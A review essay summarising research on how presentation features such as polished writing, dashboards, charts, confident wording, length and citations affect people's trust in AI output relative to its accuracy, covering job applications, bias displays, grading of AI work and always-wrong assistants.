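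The example does not account for differences in wealth. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of whether people can recognise AI-generated content, points out that applicants who could afford professional editing had an advantage long before generative AI. To that extent, polish reflected wealth, so making it cheap removes an unfair advantage as well as a useful clue.

### Has AI weakened the link?

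The best evidence comes from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used an AI model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they fitted the job, and click data to measure how long each worker had spent on the proposal. Before AI writing tools spread, raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. Employers had good reason to favor well-tailored proposals, because hired workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Much of that link reflected the time workers had spent on their proposals.

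Then the platform introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it had an average score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals in the earlier period, and those that took more time tended to score lower. In the later period, scores no longer predicted five-star completion, but time spent still did. The later sample of hired workers is smaller (1,659, down from 8,185), but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

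This is close to the Bayes example, except that even before AI, employers placed no significant value on a group of general qualities that included clear English and a professional tone. They did value signs that the worker had read the job description. AI devalued that tailoring, but general polish may never have counted for much.

Employers quickly gave less weight to tailored letters. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined 5.8 million bids on the same platform and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool's launch. The fall was larger among experienced employers. It also applied to letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. Callbacks became more closely tied to workers' reputation scores, which disadvantages newcomers, but overall hiring and job completion did not change. The first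 study had funding from Princeton and the second from Yale. Both used data from Freelancer.com, so they do not independently confirm each other.

Readers outside Freelancer.com may be slower to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI. Someone who reads an occasional message from a colleague gets much less feedback than employers on Freelancer.com, who compare dozens of bids and later find out how the job went.

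In science, the link between complex writing and quality may even have reversed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach publication if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

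Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. They may be right, but they measure quality by reviewers' approval, and reviewers may have marked papers down because they suspected AI writing. The study is not causal, its data end in June 2024, and it identifies AI use from abstracts alone. It also measures complexity by the length of sentences and words, which is an odd proxy for polish. Long sentences and words make text harder to read, so the earlier link between complex writing and publication is the opposite of what fluency would predict.

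Surveys of office workers are quoted more often but are less informative. The word "workslop", for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, comes from researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). In their September 2025 survey of full-time US desk workers, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,150 people on one page and 1,004 on another, which also reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work they receive is workslop. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. A January 2026 survey of 1,000 US employees by Zety, a commercial careers site, included only people who had already encountered workslop, so it can't show how common the problem is.

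These surveys also miss workslop that fooled its recipients, since workers can report only what they recognize. Respondents had no reliable way to know whether AI or a careless colleague was responsible for the poor work. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries in which 55% admitted passing off AI-generated material as their own. That makes it plausible that recipients often can't tell when AI produced the work, though it doesn't establish that the material was poor.

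Some polished AI work is good. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a field experiment at a British university in which AI-written exam answers went almost entirely undetected and outscored those of real students. The answers were poor evidence of what the supposed student knew, but they were better than average by the markers' standards. Polish can therefore stop being evidence about the person who submits the work even as the work improves, so a reviewer who has to approve the work needs to judge its quality separately from the submitter's ability.

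Some workers now look beyond appearance for evidence of care. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 21.8% of respondents said that checking AI-supported work before sharing it was not enough unless the sender understood it well enough to explain and answer for it. Formatting is less help to a colleague who is asked to explain a figure. Asking for an explanation works less well when the figure comes straight from an AI system, which can also explain a wrong answer fluently.

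## Do AI dashboards, charts and finished documents earn trust by their look?

AI dashboards often show information about the system behind them, such as an accuracy score, a chart of the inputs or a few similar cases. This information can raise trust even when it gives people no way to judge the system. It can also lower trust when it makes clear what the system is doing. Graders mark down poor formatting in finished work such as reports and spreadsheets, but researchers have rarely measured the effect of formatting separately from that of accuracy.

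### Trust junk

*Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, by Wall, Matzen and colleagues, uses "trust junk" to mean a visualization that raises trust in an AI system but has no meaningful connection with the model or its data. The term echoes "chart junk", or needless decoration on charts. A respected organisation's logo or references to technical papers that mean nothing to the user can be trust junk. Wall and colleagues reviewed 65 papers, and they compare design choices to knobs that can help people at a moderate setting but overwhelm or mislead them when turned up too far. Beauty is one of these knobs, and an attractive interface could hide a poor analysis.

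They sorted other researchers' findings and did not run an experiment. Two of those findings support the worry. In one study, explanations that contained no information raised trust as much as real ones. In another, on COVID-19 forecasts, the displays that people trusted most were the least likely to lead them to a correct prediction.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested the idea on a model nobody should trust. They took records of 20,000 people who sat the US bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, and built a model with a single rule: Black men fail and everyone else passes. Participants recruited online saw eight candidates with the model's prediction for each, and judged whether each candidate would pass.

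Each participant saw one of three versions of the dashboard. A baseline group of 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and some basic facts about the model, including the name of the prestigious university where it was developed. A second group of 27 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The last group of 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. The profiles of similar candidates, for instance, gave their real exam results but left out the model's predictions, which would have shown every Black man failing.

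Correll and colleagues' model was right about 93.7% of candidates, which sounds impressive to anyone who doesn't know the pass rate. A rule that passed everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, because 948 of every 1,000 candidates in the data passed. The model differs from that rule only in failing every Black man, so it gains a correct answer for each Black man who failed the exam and loses one for each who passed. It was right about 11 fewer candidates per 1,000 than the simpler rule, so it must have wrongly failed more Black men than it rightly failed, which means most Black men in the data had passed.

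People who saw the fullest dashboard agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They followed its errors 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their trust ratings averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group. The group that saw only the added accuracy statistics averaged 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either. In the baseline group, 12 of the 28 people noticed some problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the groups with more information. Nobody worked out the whole rule, and only three people came close.

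The averages also suggest that people had few errors to catch. Across all three groups, they agreed with the model on 5.9 of the eight candidates and gave the right answer on 5.3. The difference of 0.6 is the number of wrong predictions people followed minus the number they rejected. People followed about 80% of the errors overall, which implies that only about one of the eight predictions was wrong.

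If so, people with the fullest dashboard accepted about 82% of the correct predictions, compared with 69% in the other groups. Acceptance rose by 13 or 14 percentage points for both correct and wrong predictions, which looks like greater leniency. A single wrong prediction is not enough to show whether sensitivity changed as well. By the same arithmetic, people with the fullest dashboard answered correctly more often, about 73% of the time compared with 63%, because most of the predictions they accepted were correct.

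Some of the extra agreement may have been reasonable. Nearly 95% of candidates passed, and people who saw the real results of similar candidates could have inferred that most did. They would then have said "pass" more often, and so agreed more often with a model that passed nearly everyone, without trusting it more. The higher trust ratings are harder to explain this way.

The experiment tests the effect of irrelevant information more than the effect of looks, because each extra panel adds a true claim, not just visual polish. Correll and colleagues leave aesthetic appeal to future research. Every group saw the university's name, so its effect is unknown. Without a fair model for comparison, the experiment also can't show whether the panels made people worse at telling a fair model from an unfair one. The baseline group rated the model as less fair across race than the others did (3.9 out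 of 7, compared with 4.8), but the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics.

### Displays that reveal or hide bias

In an earlier study, *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) did give people a fair model to choose. They asked people which of two automated investors they would trust with their own money or a client's. One paid men and women the same return, say 50%. The other favoured one gender but paid more on average, for example 40% to men and 80% to women. In the first experiment, with 1,326 participants, people chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns in a sentence and 34.8% when they saw a bar chart. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to work out the difference between men's and women's returns, while a tall bar draws attention to the largest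 payout.

In their second experiment, they showed 410 people eight wordings and four styles of bar chart, which varied in colour and orientation. The style of the chart made little difference, but this time people chose the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments aren't comparable, because the second used only two sizes of bias and the first used many. That is a fair point, but it also means the advantage of text in the first experiment may depend on the particular returns. They report the small reversal as highly significant, but they ran the test on thousands of computer-generated resamples of the participants' answers, and with that many resamples even a trivial difference will come out as significant.

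In a third experiment, with 209 people, a one-line warning had a much larger effect than colour or orientation. People chose the fair model 38.0% of the time when neither chart had a warning. The share rose to 54.2% when a warning that the model was unfair to one gender appeared above the biased model, and fell to 25.4% when the same warning appeared above the fair model. People therefore tended to believe the warning even when the bars beside it showed that it was false.

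None of these choices is strictly right or wrong, since someone who wants the highest average return has a reason to pick the biased model. Participants' pay did not depend on their choices, so they may have been less careful with imaginary money than they would be with their own.

Some of the same researchers then studied whether people notice bias in the first place (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*). They showed 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, explanations of a model that recommended loans. The model heavily favoured men, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test. Across six existing kinds of explanatory display, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, though the correlation was modest (−0.28). The researchers' analysis suggests this was because people who understood the model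 better were more likely to see its bias.

Three experiments then tested for cause and effect. The table gives the size of each change in standard deviations.

| What the researchers changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added exact values to a display of the biased model | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fair one, in the same display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
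| Redesigned the display to make the bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Adding exact values helped people understand the model and lowered their trust in it, which was the right response to a biased model. People also trusted the fair model more than the biased one when both appeared in the same clear display. The redesign is worrying because it raised trust in the same biased model with almost no loss of comprehension. It added pop-up graphs that made the display more complicated, and it was compared with a version the researchers had simplified. The increase in trust was nearly half as large as the one from making the model fair.

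The pop-up graphs showed how the prediction would change with different inputs, so this is not a pure test of looks either. Kaufman and colleagues tried the redesign only on the biased model, so we can't tell whether it would have raised trust in a fair model by just as much, which would be leniency, or made the two models harder to tell apart.

Design can evidently help people check a model or make checking harder. A clear display should lower trust in a bad model and raise it in a good one.

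### When people ask AI for a chart

Those experiments used displays that researchers had built to explain a model, but in everyday use people often ask a chatbot to make the chart. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied novices who did this with ChatGPT. Eight of them seemed to trust ChatGPT partly because its charts looked clear, even when the charts had design flaws they did not recognise. One participant praised a chart as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts had an average of 2.4 flaws. Participants, including some who said that ChatGPT gets things wrong, rarely checked the output.

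By contrast, most of the professional chart makers interviewed for *Vibe Analysis* (2026) said they did not fully trust AI models, and several said they always check the output. Their caution may come from experience, but professionals would also want to tell an interviewer that they are careful, so the two groups may differ less in practice.

A pleasant interface may also discourage checking. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people tried an AI system for reviewing research literature and rated it highly for usability. After a short time, 22 of them said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. The researchers suspect that fluent, well-structured output makes people feel less need to check. But everyone used the same interface, so the study can't show whether a clumsier one would have made them more careful.

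### Documents that look official

Image generators can now produce whole documents with readable text and a convincing layout. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem "synthetic credibility" in *SYNCRED-BENCH*. They used GPT Image 2 to create 600 images in formats that people associate with reliable information, such as government notices, receipts, exam papers and dashboards. They mixed 100 of these with 100 real images and asked 20 university students which ones AI had made. Five students judged each image.

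The students spotted 60.2% of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real ones. Their sensitivity (d') was about 0.62 and their criterion was close to zero, so they were poor at telling the two apart but had no strong tendency to believe or doubt. Taking the majority verdict of the five judges helped, mainly by cutting the share of real images wrongly flagged to 27.0%.

These results concern where an image came from, not whether its contents are true. A real photograph of a notice can contain a false claim, and an AI-made chart can be accurate, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They did not show the students plain versions of the same claims, so it is unclear how much the official look contributed to the mistakes.

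The evidence about the official look is more direct for AI models, which did worse than the students at catching fakes. Fifteen models caught an average of 31.2% of the fakes. When they mistook a fake for a real image, their explanations cited its structured layout or template 66.1% of the time. These explanations may not reveal what caused the mistakes, but Yang and colleagues also found that detection varied with the style of the image. Compared with clean images, commercial models' detection rate was 11.1 percentage points lower for images that resembled a photo of a screen and 10.3 points lower for those that resembled a cropped screenshot.

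A photo of a screen, with its glare and tilted edges, is less polished than a clean image. It may be more convincing because it suggests that someone came across the document in real life, and because the poor photo quality could explain any flaws. If people react the same way, which Yang and colleagues did not test, a rough look can make a fake more credible.

### Which improvements do experts accept?

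AI can also restyle a figure that a scientist has already made. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 95 visualization researchers, practitioners and scientists how acceptable they found 15 ways of altering a 3D scientific image. To keep participants from fixating on a particular field, they demonstrated each alteration on a picture of a teapot. Participants rated all 15 alterations twice, first as the work of a human designer and then as the work of an AI system.

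For a human designer, the most acceptable changes were moving the camera (3.38 on a scale from 0 to 5), smoothing (3.27) and adjusting the lighting (3.19). The least acceptable were changing the shape of the data (1.40), adding a feature (1.61) and leaving one out (1.62). Acceptability seems to have depended on whether a change would affect how people interpret the data, not simply on whether it altered the data. Smoothing alters the data but scored near the top, while camera blur, which doesn't, scored much lower. A restyled figure may therefore convey something different from the original even if the numbers are unchanged.

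Participants rated every alteration lower when it was attributed to AI, although the pictures were the same. Some said that a human designer has intentions and understands the subject, whereas AI may invent details. Everyone rated the versions attributed to humans first, so some of the gap may come from people deliberately drawing a contrast.

The experts were also stricter about research papers than about social media, rating AI-enhanced images at 0.96 and 2.21 respectively on a scale from 0 to 4. They considered it very important to disclose the use of AI and to have an expert validate the result. The survey collected opinions about proper use and did not test whether a beautified figure makes anyone believe a wrong result.

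### How graders weigh formatting against accuracy

The best-known test of finished AI work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, experienced professionals compared files produced by AI models with a human expert's version, all without labels. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. They ranked each piece of work as a whole and explained their choices, so the results include their reasons but no separate scores for accuracy and appearance.

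Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders judged its work as good as the human version or better in 47.6% of cases, and it was especially strong on document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was more accurate but did less well, losing mainly because of formatting errors.

The graders may have been responding to real defects rather than being misled by appearance. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what Patwardhan and colleagues call egregious formatting errors. A client could reasonably send such files back. GPT-5 also did better than Claude on tasks that called for plain text, where there is less formatting to get wrong, although those tasks came from different occupations.

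Patwardhan and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with more detailed instructions, which told GPT-5 to convert its files to images, inspect every page and correct whatever looked wrong. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate against human experts rose by five percentage points. Nearly all of the instructions concern formatting, so better formatting probably accounts for much of the gain. But they also told the model to avoid unnecessary words and to compare its work with the original request, and either could have improved the substance of the work.

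Two professionals who compared the same files agreed only about 71% of the time, with half credit given when one of them called a tie. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version, and they rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. Those cases matter far more to an overseer than the rest, but a win rate counts a dangerous mistake the same as an ugly slide.

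Several later tests score work against a list of criteria, so their designers have to decide how much formatting should count. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), where AI agents build financial spreadsheets, the agents' scores were much closer together than their pass rates. Many of the criteria concerned structure or format, and even spreadsheets that failed the task could meet them. Someone who looked only at the scores would underestimate the differences between the agents. *DUET* (2026) tries to prevent this by instructing an AI grader to treat formatting as "real but secondary" and never to let polish stand in for correctness, though the grader may not follow those instructions.

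One way to find out is to plant known errors in otherwise good work. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) did this with seven copies of a finished project on earthquake data, each containing one error. Seven AI graders gave an average mark of 92% to the copy with a wrong main result in its headline and 93% to the copy that named the wrong data source. Six of them gave zero to a copy whose data came from a random number generator, while the seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave all three copies 100%. These results show that finished work can get an excellent mark from AI graders even when its main finding is wrong. They are not evidence that polish protected the errors or that people would mark the work the same way, because the study did not vary the project's appearance and used no human graders.

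Ignoring formatting altogether when marking would also be a mistake, because formatting sometimes carries meaning and graders would miss real errors. Experts who inspected AI-made spreadsheets for *MBABench* (2026) found inconsistent font colours and missing unit labels. An odd colour may only be untidy, but without a unit label a reader might not know whether a figure is in thousands or millions. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tests whether AI models can answer questions about professional workbooks, and in some cases the evidence lies in the layout, formatting or comments.

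### Interfaces that AI builds to order

Some AI systems now answer a question by building an interactive page. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement of up to 72% in human preference over ordinary chat, in an evaluation covering the functional, interactive and emotional sides of the user's experience. *Generative UI* (2026) reports that people overwhelmingly preferred its generated pages to both plain text and chatbots' usual lightly formatted text, but still broadly preferred pages made by human experts.

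Both evaluations measured what people preferred, which can show whether an interface is pleasant or useful but not whether people would notice a wrong number in it. A generated page may also include images, maps or simulations that the text version lacks, so people could prefer it for its content as well as its looks. An interactive page might help the hospital manager discover that the real figure is 11% if she could click on the 8% and see the records behind it. But if clicking only played an animation, she might become more confident in the wrong number.

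## What takes the place of visual polish when AI output is text?

A written answer has a length, structure, style and tone, and often citations, even if it has no colours or charts. Readers could respond to these features much as they respond to a chart's design. The features are harder to study than colour because changing one of them usually changes what the answer claims.

Suppose the hospital manager's AI system tells her only that the readmission rate was 8%, when it was actually 11%. A longer answer might add that the rate fell because of a new discharge programme, which is a second claim that might also be false. Or it might list how many patients each ward discharged and readmitted, which would let her calculate the correct rate herself. Extra length can therefore make an error more convincing or easier to catch, whereas recolouring a bar in a chart gives her no new information to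 check.

Confident wording and citations are also hard to separate from content. Deleting "probably" from "the rate was probably 8%" makes the claim stronger. A citation implies that a source exists and that it supports the answer, and either claim may be false.

The comparison with charts works best for formatting, because bold type, bullet points and highlights can change while the words stay the same. When Nguyen and colleagues added coloured highlights without changing the words, students accepted more wrong answers. The comparison is still imperfect, because headings and numbered steps can show a reader where an argument goes wrong, and a reader can ask a chatbot, unlike a chart, to explain itself.

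Few experiments on text can therefore vary only the presentation. Some researchers keep the answer fixed and vary the explanation around it. Others change the style and then check each version's accuracy, or leave the text unchanged and add something, such as a link.

### Preference, perceived accuracy and reliance

Studies of text also use "trust" or "quality" to refer to different outcomes. Besides reliance, they measure preference (how much someone likes an answer) and perceived accuracy (how likely they think it is to be correct). The hospital manager might prefer the longer answer and still suspect it is no more accurate than the short one. Votes on sites where people pick the better of two chatbot answers measure only preference.

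People's preferences can depend little on accuracy. In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of people to score 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Another group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The scorers may not have minded factual errors, or they may not have noticed them, since errors are harder to spot than refusals.

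People's ratings of accuracy may also partly reflect how good an answer seems overall. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the AI model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

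### Length and confident wording

The most careful test of length is by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They put multiple-choice and trivia questions to three AI models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now superseded) and had them word each answer in nine ways without changing the answer itself. The explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or left out, leaving a statement of about nine words. Each length had three versions, worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

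Each of 179 people read 40 questions, saw one version of the answer to each, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people gave higher probabilities to answers with longer explanations. The data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect than if they did not. For short explanations compared with none, the figure was more than 100. The extra words made people more lenient, in signal detection terms, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The data were about four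 times more likely if there was no real difference between these scores than if there was.

Confident wording also had a strong effect. People thought an answer was most likely to be correct when it was worded as sure, less likely when worded as somewhat sure, and least likely when worded as not sure. The researchers set the stated confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so it was uninformative in this experiment, although it is reasonable to take such statements seriously. These uninformative statements probably also pushed people's scores for telling right answers from wrong ones closer to 0.5.

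One of the questions shows how hard it is to change an explanation's tone without changing its content. Two carts collide and stick together, and the model correctly answers that they then have the same velocity. When prompted for uncertainty, GPT-3.5 gave as a reason for doubt that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When prompted for confidence, it gave reasons for the answer. Anyone who believed the unsure version less may have been responding to its argument as well as its tone.

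Confident wording becomes useful when it reflects how likely the model is to be right. The probabilities that AI models assign to possible answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. To simulate a system that conveys its confidence accurately, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability. People then told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations.

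However, in the multiple-choice experiments, where people also had to choose an answer themselves, they were no more accurate on questions with honest wording. They could recognise a doubtful answer but probably didn't know enough to find a better one. Across these experiments, people who rejected the AI's answer picked the right one 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions. An experiment that recorded only perceived accuracy would have made honest wording look more useful than it was.

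Hosking and colleagues had already found that confident wording might hide errors. They gave AI models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and checked a subset of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for authoritative answers. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

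That is good evidence that tone affects perceived accuracy, but it doesn't show that a confident tone makes people worse at spotting errors. The researchers compared overall error rates, which fall both when crowdworkers overlook real errors and when they stop mistakenly flagging sound answers. The researchers also checked the answers themselves, but acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased.

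Marking uncertainty with colour can lower people's trust in an answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers that Google's AI search had given to nine queries on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, either as plain text or with one added feature. Participants rated how accurate, believable, complete, unbiased and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it. Orange highlights on low-certainty passages reduced trust. Trust also fell, though by less, when green highlights marked high-certainty passages as well.

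People also spent less time on the highlighted answers. A warning that lowers trust but also shortens reading could make overseers more suspicious without making them better informed. Li and Aral did not vary whether the answers were correct, so they can't say whether the lost trust was deserved.

### Structure, fluency and rewriting by AI

If ease of reading makes text believable, simple answers should seem more accurate than complex ones. Hosking and colleagues told AI models to write either for a child or like an expert. Crowdworkers reported similar rates of factual error in both kinds of answer, but the researchers' own check found fewer errors in the complex ones. Simple language may have hidden some errors from the crowdworkers, or they may have been unable to check either kind of answer. However, more complex answers tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.53), so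 people's preferences did not match their judgements of accuracy.

When AI models repeatedly summarise a text, they change its structure and style in ways nobody asked for. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this with a version of the telephone game. They asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on the important parts of a text to another AI agent, and repeated this 100 times. A last step rewrote the result for a human reader. For each of five kinds of text, about 200 people then read either the original or the final version.

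Credibility rose most clearly for two texts on artificial sweeteners and weight, one full of hedges and the other very assertive. After rewriting, the hedged text's credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on seven-point scales, and the assertive text's from 3.42 to 4.31. Trust ratings also rose.

Readers became no more willing to use sweeteners. Their average willingness fell from 2.93 to 2.53 for the hedged text, which was not quite statistically significant, and stayed at 3.33 for the assertive one. But they became more willing to share both texts, by 1.01 and 0.54 points. Willingness to use sweeteners is an imperfect test of reliance, since someone can believe a text about them and still dislike the taste. The increased willingness to share matters because sharing could spread a claim to people who never see the original.

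Readers may have had good reason to find the rewritten texts more credible. The chains moved both hedged and assertive texts towards moderate confidence, which readers considered more appropriate. A person who distrusts a text because it overstates its case isn't being misled by presentation. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the rewritten texts as more polished, but they report no ratings of polish.

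They also warn that rewritten texts seem more authoritative while conveying less, but their evidence for the two effects comes from different texts. The loss of information is clearest for a news article about libraries, which shrank from 195 words to about 50. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the rewritten version. But the researchers report no credibility ratings for this article, and readers of the rewritten version noticed the missing information, rating it as less sufficient (2.86, compared with 3.49 for the original).

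Extra structure did not impress readers either. When AI rewrote a balanced text about data privacy, it tended to produce a framework, often with numbered points, and to drop most of the competing views. Readers found the result less fair than the original and said they understood the issue less well. The missing views probably explain much of this, so the comparison can't show what numbered points alone would do. It does show that AI rewriting doesn't always make a text more appealing.

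### Citations

Citations are easier to study than tone, because a researcher can add them to an answer without changing its words. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. The citations were small numbers that revealed a web address when the reader hovered over them. For some readers the addresses came from a relevant web search, and for others they were picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

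Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five, so having five citations rather than one made almost no difference. After adjustment for differences between participants, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones only 0.13. Ding and colleagues write that trust increased even when the citations were random, but a 0.13-point increase could be due to chance, judging by the size of the groups and the spread of the ratings.

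It is also unclear why random citations did worse than relevant ones. Readers couldn't know that a citation was random unless they pointed at it, and they pointed at citations in fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. For this discovery to explain the whole gap, each checked answer with random citations would have had to lose nearly three points, but those answers still averaged 7.55. People who checked a random citation also didn't trust the chatbot less on later questions. The gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, especially since the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

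People who checked citations gave lower ratings. Checking may have reduced their trust, but doubt could equally have led them to check. Pointing at a citation number is also a very light form of checking, and people can do it by accident, more easily with five numbers on the screen than with one.

Li and Aral's larger experiment gives firmer evidence about bad citations. Links to references increased people's trust in the AI answers and their willingness to share them, and the increase was no smaller when the references were made up or the links were broken. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but this did not lead them to distrust the bad references.

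References significantly increased trust on only three of the nine topics: jobs that AI might replace, civilian oversight of the police, and policies against inflation. They did not do so for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People may already have had firm views on some of those subjects.

Both experiments measured trust without varying the accuracy of the answers, so they can show that people trust answers more when they appear to have a source, but not whether citations lead people to accept more wrong answers. Giving people the evidence itself doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with retrieved passages or AI explanations were confident in their correct verdicts, but their average confidence was also above 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale when their verdicts were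 wrong.

### Conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask for its reasons, which ought to help expose a bad answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether talking to an assistant teaches people how reliable it is. Unlike most of the studies above, theirs measured reliance, by recording whether people changed their answers.

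Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. In some conditions, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in others they got no feedback. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

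| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Without feedback, people relied on an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as on one that had been right four times. In the second experiment, this might have been because they were unsure of the last question, so nearly everyone followed the assistant. The third experiment addressed this by ending with a question that participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and having the AI argue for the wrong answer. Even so, 48% of people abandoned their correct answer when the assistant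 had always been wrong before, and 38% did when it had always been right. The difference is not statistically significant.

With feedback, people did learn to be wary, but not always wary enough. In the first experiment, 61% still followed the assistant that had always been wrong, when about 40% would have switched by chance. Yet they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. Researchers relying on a questionnaire alone would have underestimated how much these people still followed the assistant.

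Feedback this clear is rare outside a laboratory, and people who discover mistakes may not change how much they trust the AI. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany or Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from AI. About half said such errors had not changed their trust, and 31% reported a significant loss of trust. These are self-reports, and some respondents seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example.

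Jones and colleagues also found that AI advisers succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. But these rates come from the fourth experiment, where no adviser had always been wrong, and they cover all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. The human advisers were other participants, who often had to defend an answer they had not chosen. The AI's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics far more often, and 94% of the people who talked to it realised it was an AI. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

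The last conversations in that experiment are a better test of whether people can track accuracy, because each adviser was equally likely to be arguing for a right or a wrong answer. People adopted the AI's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. These averages give a d' of about 0.44 and a c of about −0.55 for AI advisers, compared with about 0.83 and 0.03 for human advisers. People were therefore more lenient towards the AI. They may also have been worse at telling when it was wrong, but the gap in adoption between right and wrong answers did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers.

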